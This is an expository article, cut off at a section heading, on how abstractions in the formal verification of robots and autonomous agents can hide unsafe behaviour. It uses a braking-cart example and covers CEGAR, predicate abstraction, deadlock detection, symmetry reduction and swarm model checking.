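# Abstractions in the formal verification of autonomous agents, and the unsafe behaviour they can hide

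## What formal verification of an agent is, and where something can be hidden

Formal verification is the practice of proving mathematically that a system has a stated property, such as that a lift never moves with its doors open or that a program always returns a list in order. Computer scientists developed it for programs and circuits and later applied it to robots and software agents, which choose their own actions in response to what they observe. The proof is always about a model of the system, a mathematical description precise enough to reason about step by step, rather than the system itself. A robot in a building has too many possible behaviours to check one by one, so verifiers simplify the model until they can check it. This simplification can remove a behaviour that would hurt someone.

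### States, runs and an exhaustive search

A model consists of states and transitions. A state assigns a value to every variable in the model, and a transition is a permitted step from one state to the next. A run is a sequence of transitions from a starting state.

A cart moves along a corridor of 100 cells, with a wall after cell 100. Its speed is 0, 1, 2 or 3. At each step it changes its speed by at most 1, then moves as many cells as its new speed. The state is the pair (p, v), where p is the cell and v the speed, so there are 100 × 4 = 400 states. A transition leads from (p, v) to (p + v′, v′), where v′ is the new speed.

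The cart's policy is the rule that picks v′ from what the cart observes. Suppose the policy is to go as fast as possible while leaving room to stop, and to brake if no speed leaves room. Stopping from speed 3 takes three more cells (two, then one, then none), stopping from speed 2 takes one, and stopping from speed 1 takes none. From rest in cell 1, the cart passes through cells 2, 4 and 7, continues at speed 3 to cell 97, brakes through cell 99, and is at rest in cell 100 after 36 steps.

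Two things are worth proving about the cart. It should never hit the wall, which is a safety property, meaning that something bad never happens. It should also reach cell 100, which is a liveness property, meaning that something good eventually happens. Verifiers write such requirements in temporal logic, which adds words about time to ordinary logic. Only "always" and "eventually" are needed here, to say that the cart is always inside the corridor and eventually stands in cell 100.

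Tripakis (2019), in *Safety and Liveness*, defines the two terms exactly, treating a property as the set of infinite runs that satisfy it. A property is a safety property if every run that violates it has a finite beginning that no continuation can make satisfy it. For example, once the cart has hit the wall, nothing it does later undoes the crash. A property is a liveness property if every finite beginning has some continuation that satisfies it. A cart that has dawdled for a million steps may still arrive, so only an infinite run can violate the requirement to arrive. Safety alone is not enough because, as the newsletter Computer Things points out, a system that does nothing satisfies every safety property.

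Model checking answers such questions by exhaustive search. The program begins with the starting state, adds every state that one transition can reach, then every state reachable from those, and stops when it finds no new states. For the cart it finds 37 states, none of them a crash. Every run, however long, stays within these states, so the completed search proves that no run reaches a crash. To check liveness, the program looks for loops, because an endless run through finitely many states must return to one of them. A loop that never includes cell 100 is a violation.

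If the policy instead brakes one step late, the cart enters cell 100 at speed 3 and hits the wall on step 35, and the model checker prints the whole run that led there. This printed run, called a counterexample, is a large part of the method's appeal because it shows an engineer where the fault lies. *Model Checking* (Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis, 2009) traces the method to papers from 1981, which Clarke and Emerson wrote in the United States and Sifakis wrote independently in France.

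### Making the model smaller

Five carts with 400 states each have 400^5 combined states, about 10^13. A program that examined a million states a second would need four months to check them all, and with a sixth cart it would need 130 years. This exponential growth is called the state explosion, and it has shaped the field from the start. In the title of a talk about his career, Clarke described a 27-year quest to overcome it. In robotics, Fisher, Cardoso and colleagues (2021), in *An Overview of Verification and Validation Challenges for Inspection Robots*, warn that formal methods quickly become intractable without severe abstractions of the robot's surroundings.

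An abstraction is a smaller model used in place of a larger one, made by leaving out or merging detail. Suppose a verifier replaces the 100 cells with ten blocks of ten. One cart now has 40 states and five carts together have about 10^8, which a computer can handle. To lose no behaviour, the small model must allow a step from one block to another whenever the original allows a step from any cell in the first block to any cell in the second. The result is called an over-approximation because it permits everything the original permits, and more.

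The extra behaviour causes false alarms. In the last block, a cart at speed 3 might be in cell 97, from which it can stop, or in cell 100, from which it cannot. The small model does not distinguish the two, so the search reports a crash even for the careful policy. This is a spurious counterexample, an error that the original model cannot produce, and someone has to spend time finding that out. But if the search finds no crash in an over-approximation, the original model has none either. A method with this guarantee is called sound. The next section gives the exact conditions for merged states.

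An under-approximation errs the other way, by dropping behaviours of the original model. A verifier might keep all 100 cells but follow the carts for only 30 steps. Any crash it finds can also happen in the original model, but it misses the crash on step 35, when the cart that brakes late hits the wall. Many practical simplifications add some behaviours and drop others, so they can err in both directions. Fisher and colleagues mention both false positives and false negatives.

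### Three places for danger to hide

The model may leave out the dangerous behaviour. Suppose the corridor floor is wet and braking sometimes fails, leaving the speed unchanged. If braking fails once in cell 97, the cart reaches cell 100 at speed 3, and the next step takes it into the wall even if the brakes work from then on. The proof about the dry corridor is still valid. A faster computer or a better search would not have found the crash, because the model does not include braking failures. The reality gap is roboticists' term for the difference between how a model or simulator behaves and how the real system behaves.

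Unsafe behaviour can also be in the model and disappear when the verifier makes the model smaller. The late-braking cart and the 30-step search are an example. The same thing happens if a verifier includes the wet floor, finds the model too large, and takes the floor out again. With this loss, unlike the reality gap, a full model exists, at least on paper, and the verifier can compare the reduced model with it mathematically. Soundness describes only how these two models relate, not whether either matches the real floor.

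An agent can also cause harm that the property does not cover. If a second cart with the same policy sets off down the corridor after the first has parked, it also stops short of the wall, in cell 100, where the first cart is standing. The model contains the collision and the search visits that state, but the property concerns only the wall, so the model checker returns a proof. This can happen even when the model is faithful and the reduction is sound.

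### What a proof of correctness is about

In *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), a paper for a symposium on unintentional nuclear war, the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith argued that much of this is unavoidable. The paper begins with a false alarm. On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large group of Soviet missiles on the way to the United States because the rising moon was reflecting its radar signal. The people assessing the threat doubted the report, partly because Khrushchev was in New York at the time.

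Smith argued that proving the warning system correct would not have helped. The designers of any program must first choose a model of the problem, and that model has to leave out most of the world to be useful. In terms of the model, they then write a specification, which describes what the system should do, and a program, which describes how to do it. A proof of correctness shows that anything that obeys the program will satisfy the specification. Because the proof only relates one formal description to another, Smith wanted computer scientists to call the result "relative consistency" instead of "correctness". It doesn't establish how the model relates to the world, and he thought that no theory of that relation existed. A designer who had not thought of the moon would have left it out of both the specification and the program, and the proof would still have succeeded. Simulation can't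 establish how the model relates to the world either, because it also runs on a model.

Smith also gave an example of a property that omits what its author cares about. Suppose a specification requires a program to take a number C and find A and B with A × B = C. A program that returns 1 and 14 when given 14 provably meets it. If the specification is changed to forbid the number 1, a new version may return −1 and −14. A refrigerator is harder to specify, because hardly anyone would think to write down that it must not fling projectiles when the door opens. Smith granted that proofs are useful, mostly because attempting one forces people to spell out their assumptions, which exposes bugs.

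The philosopher James Fetzer put the case more sharply in *Program Verification* (1988), which distinguished algorithms from programs. An algorithm is a logical structure, so deduction can establish facts about it. A program running on a computer is part of a physical, causal system, and people can learn how such a system will behave only from experience, which leaves some uncertainty. He concluded that verification as a completely reliable guarantee of performance was "not even a theoretical possibility".

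In *Editorial Process Verification*, Ardis, Basili and eight other verifiers (1989) called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". They said it attacked a straw man, since nobody in the field promised an absolute guarantee about hardware. Fetzer answered that his target was the computer scientist Tony Hoare, who had written that all the consequences of executing a program can in principle be found from its text by deduction. The mathematician Richard Dudley later pointed out that a quotation in the debate had left out Hoare's qualification "in any given environment", which matters for agents because most of the difficulty in verifying them comes from their environment.

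The logician Jon Barwise reviewed the more substantial replies in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989). Bevier, Smith (a different Smith) and Young held that the gap between a physical logic gate and its mathematical description is too small to matter, and that verification aims at accurate prediction, as any physical science does. Barwise treated verification as applied mathematics. A theorem about a model applies to the world to the extent that the model fits, and people still predict orbits even though they can't prove the fit. He distinguished the correctness of a program from that of a whole computer system, which also depends on models of its surroundings and users. He thought those models were far worse than the models of computers.

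John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, drew a similar distinction in a draft reply, *The Very Idea of Program Verification* (1989). If a program clears aircraft to land, whether it issues the right instructions for its inputs is a purely mathematical question. Proving that the aircraft land safely is possible only within a mathematical theory of pilots and aircraft, because safe landings depend on sensors, radio links and pilots following instructions.

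Barwise and McCarthy seem to have a stronger argument than Fetzer, because his doubt applies most to the link between a program and its processor, where the models are very good. Their replies don't resolve Smith's doubt, because it concerns the moon, the pilots and the wet floor. Even one of the ten angry signatories, the software safety specialist Nancy Leveson, later adopted Smith's wording. In a column quoted by the blogger egdaylight, she wrote that formal verification can show "only the consistency of two formal models".

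### What researchers use on robots

Two literature surveys, with two authors in common, review the formal methods that researchers apply to robots. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2019) covered 63 papers from 2007 to 2018. *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues, 2025) extended the period to 2024 and covered 181 papers.

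| Method | Luckcuck and colleagues (63 papers) | Azaiez and colleagues (181 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Model checking | 32 | 130 |
| Runtime monitoring or verification | 3 | 24 |
| Theorem proving | 3 | 18 |
| Several formal methods combined | 8 | 31 |
| Formal software frameworks | 10 | no such category |
| Synthesis of plans | no such category | 17 |
| Synthesis of controllers | no such category | 15 |
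| Specification only | no such category | 6 |

A paper can appear in more than one row. In theorem proving, a person and a computer build a logical proof together, which can cover infinitely many states. A runtime monitor checks the system while it runs and can block or replace an action. Synthesis starts from the property and constructs a plan or controller that satisfies it.

Model checking accounts for about half of the older set and 72 per cent of the newer one. This is weak evidence of a rise, because Azaiez and colleagues searched different databases with broader terms and warn against a straightforward comparison. Their search terms also explicitly included model checking, runtime verification and theorem proving, which favours those three. Still, model checking clearly dominates, so state explosion and the abstractions that limit it affect most of this literature. Only 31 of the 181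 papers apply formal methods to a component that uses machine learning or something similar, though the number per year has been growing since 2018.

As Smith might have predicted, Luckcuck and colleagues found that some studies verify a robot's decisions and ignore its environment. Others assume that the environment is static and known in advance, or that some component will turn raw sensor data into reliable true-or-false statements. More encouragingly, they cite a study in which Sotiropoulos and colleagues took 33 bugs that had appeared in a robot's field test and reproduced all but one in a crude simulation. Luckcuck and colleagues suggest that crude formal models might do as well. That may be true, but the 33 bugs are only the ones that the field test happened to trigger. If the floor was dry that day, they would not include a bug that appears only on a wet floor.

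## 1977 to 2000: Merging states without missing errors

Merging the corridor's 100 cells into ten blocks caused a false alarm, but it could not have hidden a crash. That guarantee depends on how the verifier builds the smaller model. Computer scientists worked out the conditions under which it holds between 1977 and 2000, mostly for programs, chips and communication protocols, and roboticists later used the results.

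### Calculating with sets of values

In 1977 Patrick and Radhia Cousot published a general theory of such simplifications, which they called abstract interpretation. The idea is to run a program on descriptions of sets of values instead of on single values. For example, if all we know is that a cart is 4 to 6 cells from an obstacle and will move 2 cells closer in the next step, subtracting 2 from both bounds gives a new distance of 2 to 4 cells. This covers all three possible starting distances in one calculation.

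Two functions connect values and descriptions. One, usually written α, turns a set of values into the tightest description that covers it. The other, γ, turns a description back into all the values that fit it. Applying α and then γ can add values but never lose any. For example, the set {4, 6} becomes "4 to 6", which also covers 5. If each operation on descriptions covers every result that the original operation could give, the final description covers every result of the whole calculation, so an error outside it cannot occur. If a loop in the program keeps widening the bounds, the analysis can switch to a broader description, such as "4 or more", so that it finishes.

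Merging states can cause false alarms. According to *Abstract Interpretation*, an online introduction to the theory, it is easy to design a verification tool that is unsound and may never finish, but much harder to design one that is sound and always finishes. No such tool can also avoid every false alarm, because no algorithm can settle these questions for every program. Some industrial tools raise few or no false alarms, but only for particular families of programs and properties.

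### Existential abstraction

Most early uses of abstract interpretation collected facts about each point in a program, typically for a compiler, which can trade accuracy for speed. Clarke, Grumberg and Long (1994), in *Model Checking and Abstraction*, adapted the idea to model checking, where the transitions between states matter. Their method starts with a function h that assigns every state of the original model to a group. The groups are the states of the small model, and two rules determine how it behaves:

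- A group is a starting group if at least one of its members is a starting state.
- Group A has a transition to group B if at least one member of A has a transition to at least one member of B.

Verifiers call this existential abstraction, because both rules ask only whether a suitable member exists.

Searching the small model misses no crash, because every run of the original model has a matching run in the small one. Take any run s₀, s₁, s₂, … of the original. Since s₀ is a starting state, h(s₀) is a starting group. Since the original has a transition from s₀ to s₁, the small model has one from h(s₀) to h(s₁), and the same holds for every later step. So h(s₀), h(s₁), h(s₂), … is a run of the small model. If the original had a run to a crash, the small model would have a run to the group that contains the crash. If the search finds no such run, the original is safe.

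Clarke and his co-authors proved the same for every property about what must happen on all runs, including liveness properties such as "every run eventually reaches cell 100".

The two rules give the smallest model for which the proof works, and the proof still holds if the model has extra transitions. This is useful because applying the rules exactly may require first building the original model, which may be too large to build. Clarke and colleagues therefore computed a somewhat looser model directly from the program's text by abstracting each elementary operation separately. This method can add extra transitions when two conditions hold for different members of a group but not for the same member. For example, among the distances from 1 to 6, one is below 2 and another is above 5. A tool that checks these conditions one at a time will allow a step that requires both, although no single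 distance meets both.

A well-chosen h can save a lot of work. In one example, their model checker could not directly handle a circuit that multiplies two 16-bit numbers. They replaced one factor and the result by their remainders after division by 5, then repeated the check with 7, 9, 11 and 32. The remainder of a product depends only on the remainders of its factors. No two of these divisors share a prime factor, and their product, 110,880, exceeds the 65,536 possible results, so the five remainders together determine the result. All the checks together took just under half an hour.

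The property allowed the circuit to report an overflow instead of giving a result, so a circuit that always reported an overflow would have passed. The researchers therefore ran another check with a different h, which kept only the number of binary digits in each number. This check showed that the overflow signal was right except in borderline cases, where the number of digits is not enough to determine whether there is an overflow.

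### Removing false alarms in a loop

The cart shows what happens when h is too coarse. Let d be its distance to the wall and v its speed. As before, d falls by the new speed at each step. The cart hits the wall if d reaches 0 or less. It starts at any speed with d at 7 or more, and can change to any other speed while d stays in that range. Whenever d is 6 or less, the cart brakes, lowering its speed by 1 per step until it stops.

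Suppose h keeps the speed but replaces d by "far" (7 or more), "near" (1 to 6) or "hit" (0 or less). The search reports a crash in which the cart is far at speed 3, then near at speed 3, then hits the wall. Each step is possible on its own, since a cart at d = 7 can move to d = 4 at speed 3, and a cart at d = 2 and speed 3 brakes to speed 2 and hits the wall. But no cart can take both steps in a row, because one that enters the near zone at speed 3 does so at d = 4, 5 or 6, where it still has room to stop.

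Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues (2000), in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement*, automated the response to such alarms:

1. Build a coarse abstraction from the conditions that appear in the program and the property.
2. Search it. If the property holds, stop, because it holds in the original as well.
3. If the search finds a counterexample, follow it through the original model, keeping the set of all states that match it so far. If some state matches to the end, the error is real, so report it.
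4. If the set becomes empty, the counterexample is spurious. Take the last group that the run could really reach, and separate the members it reached from the members that supplied the false exit. Then return to step 2.

In the cart's near group at speed 3, the reached states are d = 4, 5 and 6. The false exit comes from d = 1 and 2, and d = 3 is neither reached nor a source of the false exit. Finding the split that adds the fewest groups is NP-hard, meaning nobody knows an efficient general method, so the program puts leftover states, here d = 3, with the states that have the false exit. This splits "near" into two groups, d = 4 to 6 and d = 1 to 3.

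The next search finds another crash. The cart is far at speed 3, then in the 4-to-6 group at speed 3, then in the 1-to-3 group at speed 2, and then hits the wall. This crash is also spurious, because only a cart at d = 1 would crash from speed 2, and a braking cart enters the 1-to-3 group at speed 2 only at d = 2 or 3. After the program separates d = 1 from d = 2 and 3, the search finds no crash, and the proof is complete.

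The refinement loop always ends on a finite model when the counterexample is a path or a loop, because each split creates more groups and every group must contain at least one state. In the worst case, every group shrinks to a single state and the abstract model is as large as the original. The method worked well on the design of a Fujitsu multimedia processor, which two existing model checkers had been unable to handle. The program abstracted 144 variables, refined the abstraction three times and found a previously unknown bug. Automatic verification has since become common for ordinary software too. Beyer and Strejček (2026), in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)*, evaluated 61 verifiers for C programs on 36,402 tasks.

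### Choosing groups with predicates

The boundaries that the loop found for the cart have a simple explanation. Braking from speed v carries the cart another (v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 0 cells, which adds up to v(v − 1)/2. The cart therefore needs d to be at least 2 at speed 2 and at least 4 at speed 3. The loop discovered these distances one speed at a time, and a faster cart would need more rounds. A single predicate, meaning a statement that is true or false of each state, covers every speed:

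d > v(v − 1)/2

It holds at the start, where d is at least 7 and the right-hand side is at most 3. Braking preserves it. If the cart is moving, its new speed is v − 1 and its new distance is d − (v − 1). Subtracting v − 1 from both sides of the predicate gives

d − (v − 1) > v(v − 1)/2 − (v − 1) = (v − 1)(v − 2)/2

This is the same predicate with the new distance and speed. If the cart is standing still, neither changes. When the cart is free to choose its speed, it starts the step at d = 7 or more and moves at most 3 cells, so d is still at least 4 and the predicate holds again. Since v(v − 1)/2 is never negative, d always stays above 0. The argument doesn't depend on the corridor's length, so it would also cover an infinitely long one.

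Graf and Saidi (1997) described predicate abstraction in *Construction of Abstract State Graphs with PVS*, and researchers have since applied it to neural policies. The user supplies a list of predicates, which are statements that are true or false of each state, and the method groups together states that agree on all of them. For each group, transition and predicate, a theorem prover tries to show that the predicate must be true after the transition, or that it must be false. If it can show neither, the abstraction allows both. A weak prover therefore causes extra false alarms but never missed errors.

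Their tool took candidate predicates from the property and from the guards, the conditions under which a transition can occur. For the cart these are d > 6 and d > 0, which give exactly the groups far, near and hit. The predicate that completes the proof appears nowhere in the cart's policy, so the user has to think of it. Graf and Saidi argued that this is still easier than the older approach, in which the user had to supply a full statement of what is true throughout every run. With their method, the user only has to name a relevant predicate, and the tool computes when it holds.

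They tried the method on a Philips protocol for sending packets of messages over an unreliable channel. Packets could be any length and the retry limit could be any number, so the protocol had infinitely many states. Using 19 predicates from the guards, the tool produced an abstraction with 475 states in five hours. Earlier proofs of the same protocol had needed a lot of human help.

### What a sound abstraction can still hide

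These guarantees apply to properties that must hold on every run. Existential abstraction adds behaviour, so it can hide the fact that a behaviour needed for safety is missing.

A deadlock is a state with no transition out of it. Suppose an emergency stop locks the cart in place at d = 5 and nothing in the model releases it. If h groups this state with a working cart at d = 5, the group has an exit because the working cart has one, so a search for groups without exits misses the deadlock. Although "the cart never gets stuck" resembles an ordinary safety property, it requires that another step always exist, and the abstraction can add a step that the locked cart doesn't have.

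Clarke and colleagues pointed this out in 1994 and said that a verifier would have to prove a stronger property, that the system makes progress. In a footnote, one of the three called this the better thing to prove anyway, as someone who "prefers systems that will do something useful to those that might". Even then, the logic they used describes only infinite runs, so a proof that every run reaches the charger would not cover a cart that locks up on the way. For programs that finish, they solved this by giving the final state a transition to itself. Doing the same for the locked cart's state creates an endless run in which the cart stands still, which violates the requirement to arrive.

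Chaki, Clarke and colleagues (2004), in *Automated, Compositional and Iterative Deadlock Detection*, changed the abstraction instead. They named each transition after an action and said a state "refuses" an action if it has no transition with that name. A deadlocked state refuses every action. Under the usual rules, a group of states refuses an action only if all its members do, which is how the exit from the working cart hides the locked one. Chaki and colleagues said the group refuses an action if any member does. Every real deadlock then appears in the abstraction, along with some false ones, which a refinement loop removes.

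One of their tests used about 1,500 lines of code from a robot control system made by ABB, in which several threads exchange messages and wait for replies. The proof that it could not deadlock took 1,446 seconds, close to their limit of 1,500 seconds, which a simpler method exceeded. They also found a real deadlock in MicroC/OS, an operating system for embedded processors.

Claims about what an agent is able to do can fail in a similar way. Suppose engineers limit the cart's speed to 2 and install its charger directly in front of the wall, at d = 1. The cart now enters the braking zone at d = 5 or 6 and stops at d = 4, 5 or 6, so it can never charge. A verifier gives the charger its own group and merges the distances from 2 to 6. The merged group includes the state with d = 2 and speed 2, from which the cart would brake to speed 1 and roll up to the charger. The real cart never enters that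 state, but one such state is enough to give the whole group a transition to the charger. The small model therefore has a run that reaches the charger, and the claim that the cart can reach it appears true.

One remedy is to merge states only when the smaller model will behave exactly like the original, so that claims that a run exists also carry over. In the experience of Clarke and colleagues, this generally allows very little simplification.

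*Parameterized Verification of Deadlock Freedom in Symmetric Cache Coherence Protocols* (Bingham, Greenstreet and Bingham, 2011) uses two sets of transitions between the same groups. The first is an over-approximation, which finds every group the system might get into. The second is an under-approximation, which contains a step from A to B only if every reachable member of A has a path to some member of B. From each group found with the first set, the search must find a path to the goal using only the second. It would find none for the cart, because a cart at rest in the merged group stays there, so the check would correctly fail. The researchers used the method, with some human guidance, on two protocols that keep processors' copies of shared data consistent.

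This doesn't solve the problem completely. *The Existence of Finite Abstractions for Branching Time Model Checking* (2004) showed that the abstraction frameworks of its time were inherently unable to prove some true claims that a run exists. It proposed a complete framework, in which the verifier can replace a group with a set of more precise groups.

Merging states can also make the labels that a property refers to inaccurate. Under the definition Clarke and colleagues gave in 2000, a group has every label that any of its members has. Suppose a group contains the distances from 0 to 3, and every state with d above 0 is labelled "clear". The whole group then gets this label, including the crash at d = 0, so a cart that drives into the wall passes a check that it is always clear. Their theorem rules this out by requiring all members of a group to agree on every label that the property uses.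 The paper's tool meets this requirement automatically because it starts by merging only states that agree on every condition in the property and in the program being checked. Someone who groups states by hand has to check that the requirement is met.

### Deleting false alarms by hand

An engineer who knows the system well can often recognise a false alarm, but deleting the transition that causes it can hide a real fault later. The 2000 paper has an example of a false alarm for a traffic light that goes from red to green to yellow and back to red. If h merges green and yellow into "go", this group has a transition to itself, because green leads to yellow. The search then reports that the light might never turn red again. An engineer could delete this loop, and the verdict would be correct for this light. If someone later installed a controller that can stick on green, the search would miss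 the fault, because the loop that represented it would be gone.

The same thing can happen with the cart. In the model with the groups far, near and hit, the cart can hit the wall only from the near group at speed 2 or speed 3, and both cases are false alarms. If an engineer deletes them, no crash is possible in the model, whatever the policy does inside the near zone. If a colleague then changes the policy so that the cart brakes only when d is 5 or less, and updates the boundary between far and near but keeps the deletions, the check still passes. But a cart at d = 6 and speed 3 now moves to d = 3, brakes to d = 1, and then hits the wall at speed 1.

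Clarke and colleagues wrote in 2000 that abstraction was typically done by hand, as it was when a team checked part of a spacecraft's control software in 1997. Fujitsu's engineers also cut the description of the multimedia processor by hand, from about 61,500 lines to 10,600, before the automatic method began. The guarantee covers the shorter version, and the paper does not prove that this version kept all the behaviour of the longer one. An earlier study had also verified the design, using a search that users restricted by supplying conditions. Such a search can miss an error outside those conditions, but the paper does not say whether this is why the bug had gone unnoticed.

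A verifier can use an engineer's knowledge soundly. In the approach that Bingham and colleagues extended, the engineer states the reason for ignoring an alarm as a conjecture about all reachable states. The verifier uses the conjecture to remove transitions, then has to prove both the conjecture and the original property in the reduced model. Using the conjecture while proving it is sound because the first step to break it would start from a state where it was still true, so that step would remain in the model. For the cart, the conjecture is d > v(v − 1)/2. It removes both false alarms, and if the cart starts braking one cell too late, the check fails at the step from d = 6 to d = 3, two steps before the crash.

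## 1993 to 2020: Treating identical robots as interchangeable

Deciding which states to merge usually takes either insight or a refinement loop. When a model contains several identical robots, however, the obvious choice is to merge states that differ only in which robot is which, because that difference rarely matters. For example, the same things can go wrong whether cart 1 is charging while cart 2 waits or the reverse. Merging such states is called symmetry reduction. It hides no unsafe behaviour if the robots in the model really are interchangeable, but it can if they are wrongly assumed to be.

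### Renumbering the robots

*Symmetry and Model Checking* (Emerson and Sistla, 1996) sets out the theory for systems built from identical processes. A permutation here is a way of renumbering the robots. It is a symmetry of the model if it leaves the transitions unchanged, meaning that whenever the model has a transition from s to t, it also has one from the renumbered s to the renumbered t. The states that symmetries can turn into one another form an orbit. If one of three carts is charging, one is waiting and one is parked, the orbit has six states, one for each way of assigning the carts to those activities. If one is charging and two are waiting, the orbit has only three.

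The reduced model, called the quotient, has one state for each orbit. Its transitions follow the rule for existential abstraction, which here adds no behaviour. If one member of an orbit has a transition into another orbit, then by symmetry every other member does too. Every run of the quotient therefore matches a run of the original, so the quotient causes no false alarms and can't hide a deadlock.

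Five carts can be renumbered in 5! = 120 ways, so treating them as interchangeable cuts the number of states by at most a factor of 120. The 400^5 combined states of the five carts in the corridor fall into about 8.7 × 10^10 orbits, a reduction by a factor of 117, because some orbits contain fewer than 120 states. At a million states per second, the search would take a day instead of four months.

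The program also has to recognise when a new state belongs to an orbit it has already visited, which Clarke, Jha and colleagues call the orbit problem. For the carts, it can sort the five pairs of position and speed and store the sorted list. This becomes harder if robots store one another's numbers, as in "follow cart 4", because renumbering changes those entries too. *Better Verification Through Symmetry* (Ip and Dill, 1993) therefore lets the program keep several representatives of an orbit when finding a single one would take too long. This is still sound because the program only repeats some work. On a protocol that keeps processors' copies of shared data consistent, using symmetry cut the number of states by over 90 per cent and the running time by over 40 per cent.

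### Rules and properties that mention a number

Identically built robots can still behave differently if a rule uses their ID numbers. Suppose carts 1 and 2 share a crossing, and each is away, waiting or crossing. A waiting cart enters unless a lower-numbered cart is waiting or crossing, so cart 1 ignores cart 2 even when cart 2 is already in the crossing. A full search of the possible states finds the resulting crash, in which cart 2 enters while cart 1 is away, and cart 1 then arrives and drives into it.

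Suppose a program wrongly treats the carts as interchangeable. It stores a single state for "one crossing, one waiting" and, to save time, works out the next steps from that state alone. If it sorts the modes alphabetically, the stored state has cart 1 crossing and cart 2 waiting. Cart 2 gives way, so the carts don't crash. The program never examines the state with the roles reversed, which leads to a crash, so it reports that the carts are safe. A quotient built by working out the next steps from every state in the orbit would have included the crash, but this extra work gives up most of the saving.

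Ip and Dill prevented this mistake by adding a data type called a scalarset to the modelling language of their verification tool, Murφ. A scalarset is for numbers that serve only as names. A model can copy such a number, test whether two are equal, and use one to look up an entry in a table, but it can't test which of two is larger, do arithmetic with them, or mention a particular one. Murφ would therefore reject the rule for the crossing, and the engineer would have to give up the reduction or rewrite the rule. The engineer might change it to "any waiting cart may enter an empty crossing", which is symmetric and safe but isn't the rule that the carts follow.

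The property has to be symmetric as well. "No two carts collide" means the same after any renumbering, but "cart 3 never enters the server room" does not. Emerson and Sistla therefore use only permutations that preserve both the model and the property. For the property about cart 3, these are the 4! = 24 permutations that do not renumber cart 3. *Symmetry and Reduced Symmetry In Model Checking* (2004) lists four early methods with this kind of restriction, including Emerson and Sistla's and Ip and Dill's.

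The quotient can hide a violation of "every cart eventually charges", even though the property looks symmetric. Suppose that at every moment one cart is charging and four are waiting. The quotient stores the same state each time, whether the carts take turns or cart 5 never charges. Emerson and Sistla's definition prevents this error by also requiring each permutation to leave the parts of the property unchanged. This property combines five claims, one about each cart, and only the permutation that moves no cart leaves all five unchanged. Emerson and Sistla recommend splitting such a property into its parts. If the carts are interchangeable and start in the same condition, proving the claim for cart 1 proves it for all of them, and that proof can still use the 24 permutations that leave cart 1 in place.

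### Counting robots instead of tracking them

When robots are fully interchangeable and each has only a few modes, a counter abstraction can represent their combined state by recording only how many robots are in each mode. For example, 100 robots that are each searching, carrying or resting have 3^100 combined states, about 5 × 10^47, but only (102 × 101)/2 = 5,151 possible lists of counts.

If the original model tracks only each robot's mode, each list of how many robots are in each mode corresponds to one orbit, a set of states that differ only in which robot is which, so nothing is lost by counting. Usually, though, the verifier has already dropped each robot's position and kept only its mode, which can lose information.

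In *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Swarm Behaviours* (2010), Konur, Dixon and Fisher used counters to study a swarm of robots that forages for food. Each robot is searching, grabbing food, carrying it to the nest, returning without any, or resting. Food adds to the swarm's energy and searching uses it up. The researchers used PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities. They wrote that without counters they could not have verified even tens of robots together, whereas with counters they checked swarms of 100 to 500.

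In example runs with 100 robots, the swarm gained energy when the chance of finding food was above 0.5 per step and lost energy when it was below. The researchers then used PRISM to calculate the probability that the swarm's energy never falls below its initial level between 2,000 seconds and the end of the run at 10,000 seconds. They let the swarm size range from 100 to 500 and the chance of finding food from 0 to 1, and the result was 0.59. In a scenario where food became scarcer over time, PRISM confirmed that a swarm starting with 2 million units of energy always kept more than 1.9 million.

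These results are less informative about bad luck than they seem, because the model uses equations to calculate how many robots should change mode at each step and rounds the answer to a whole number. If 100 robots are searching and each has a 10 per cent chance of finding food, exactly ten find some in the model, never only three. The 0.59 therefore probably reflects mainly how many of the settings were favourable, rather than the chance that a particular swarm runs short of energy.

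The model can't show a collision either, because it doesn't include the robots' positions. Ten robots in the grabbing mode might be spread across the arena or crowded around one piece of food. The original design of the swarm included avoidance manoeuvres, but the researchers left them out of the model. They published a journal study of the same kind of swarm in 2012, *Analysing Robot Swarm Behaviour via Probabilistic Model Checking*. In *Verifying Properties of Robot Swarms*, a set of slides about this work, Dixon (2015) suggested adding an avoidance mode to every mode except resting. The model would then count the robots that are trying to avoid something, but without positions it still couldn't show whether they succeed.

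### Keeping positions: the alpha algorithm

Dixon, Winfield and colleagues, in *Towards Temporal Verification of Swarm Robotic Systems* (2012), kept the robots' positions in the model, which limited the size of swarm they could verify. They studied the alpha algorithm, which Julien Nembrini had developed to keep a swarm together using only short-range radio. A robot drives forward and counts the neighbours within radio range. If the number drops below a threshold α, it turns round. Once it has enough neighbours again, it turns in a random direction so that the swarm doesn't clump together.

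Their model puts the robots on a square grid whose opposite edges join, with at most one robot per square. Each robot has four possible headings and two modes, so on a 5 × 5 grid it has 25 × 4 × 2 = 200 states. Two robots have 40,000 combined states and three have 8 million. The researchers checked whether every robot is in contact with another infinitely often, which means that a robot may lose contact but must always regain it. They did this with α = 1, for two robots on grids up to 8 × 8 and for three on the smaller ones.

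The answer depended on how time was modelled. The property failed in every case when the robots moved at freely varying speeds or took turns. When all robots moved at once, it held for two robots and failed for three. In one counterexample, robots 1 and 2 drive north together while robot 3 drives south and loses contact after one step. Robots 1 and 2 are still in contact with each other, so they do not detect the loss and keep driving north. Robot 3 turns round and follows them at the same speed, so it never catches up.

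This failure is real, since the researchers reproduced it in a simulation without the small grid, and it matches a flaw that Nembrini had already described and tried to fix in a later algorithm. They also proved that a failure of this kind on one grid also occurs on any larger grid, provided it doesn't depend on the joined edges. The theorem covers only failures, so it doesn't extend the successful check of two robots to larger grids.

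That success also depends on assuming that the robots all move at the same time. Dixon and colleagues had expected a model with varying speeds to be more realistic, but it allowed one robot to take hundreds of steps while another stood still. They chose simultaneous movement because real robots check their connections several times per movement step and so react at almost the same time. This argument is reasonable for the robots they had, but the property had already failed when two robots took strict turns, so a delay of a single step can separate a pair permanently. A robot with a slow radio might behave more like the model they rejected.

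The model also assumes that robots never collide. The file for two robots contains a condition that they are never in the same square, and the model checker discards any step that would break it. But in one of the published counterexamples, two robots facing each other in neighbouring squares change places in a single step. Real robots would drive into each other. The condition allows the swap because the robots are not in the same square at the end of the step. The property being checked is only about radio contact, so it doesn't rule out the swap either.

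### From a few robots to any number

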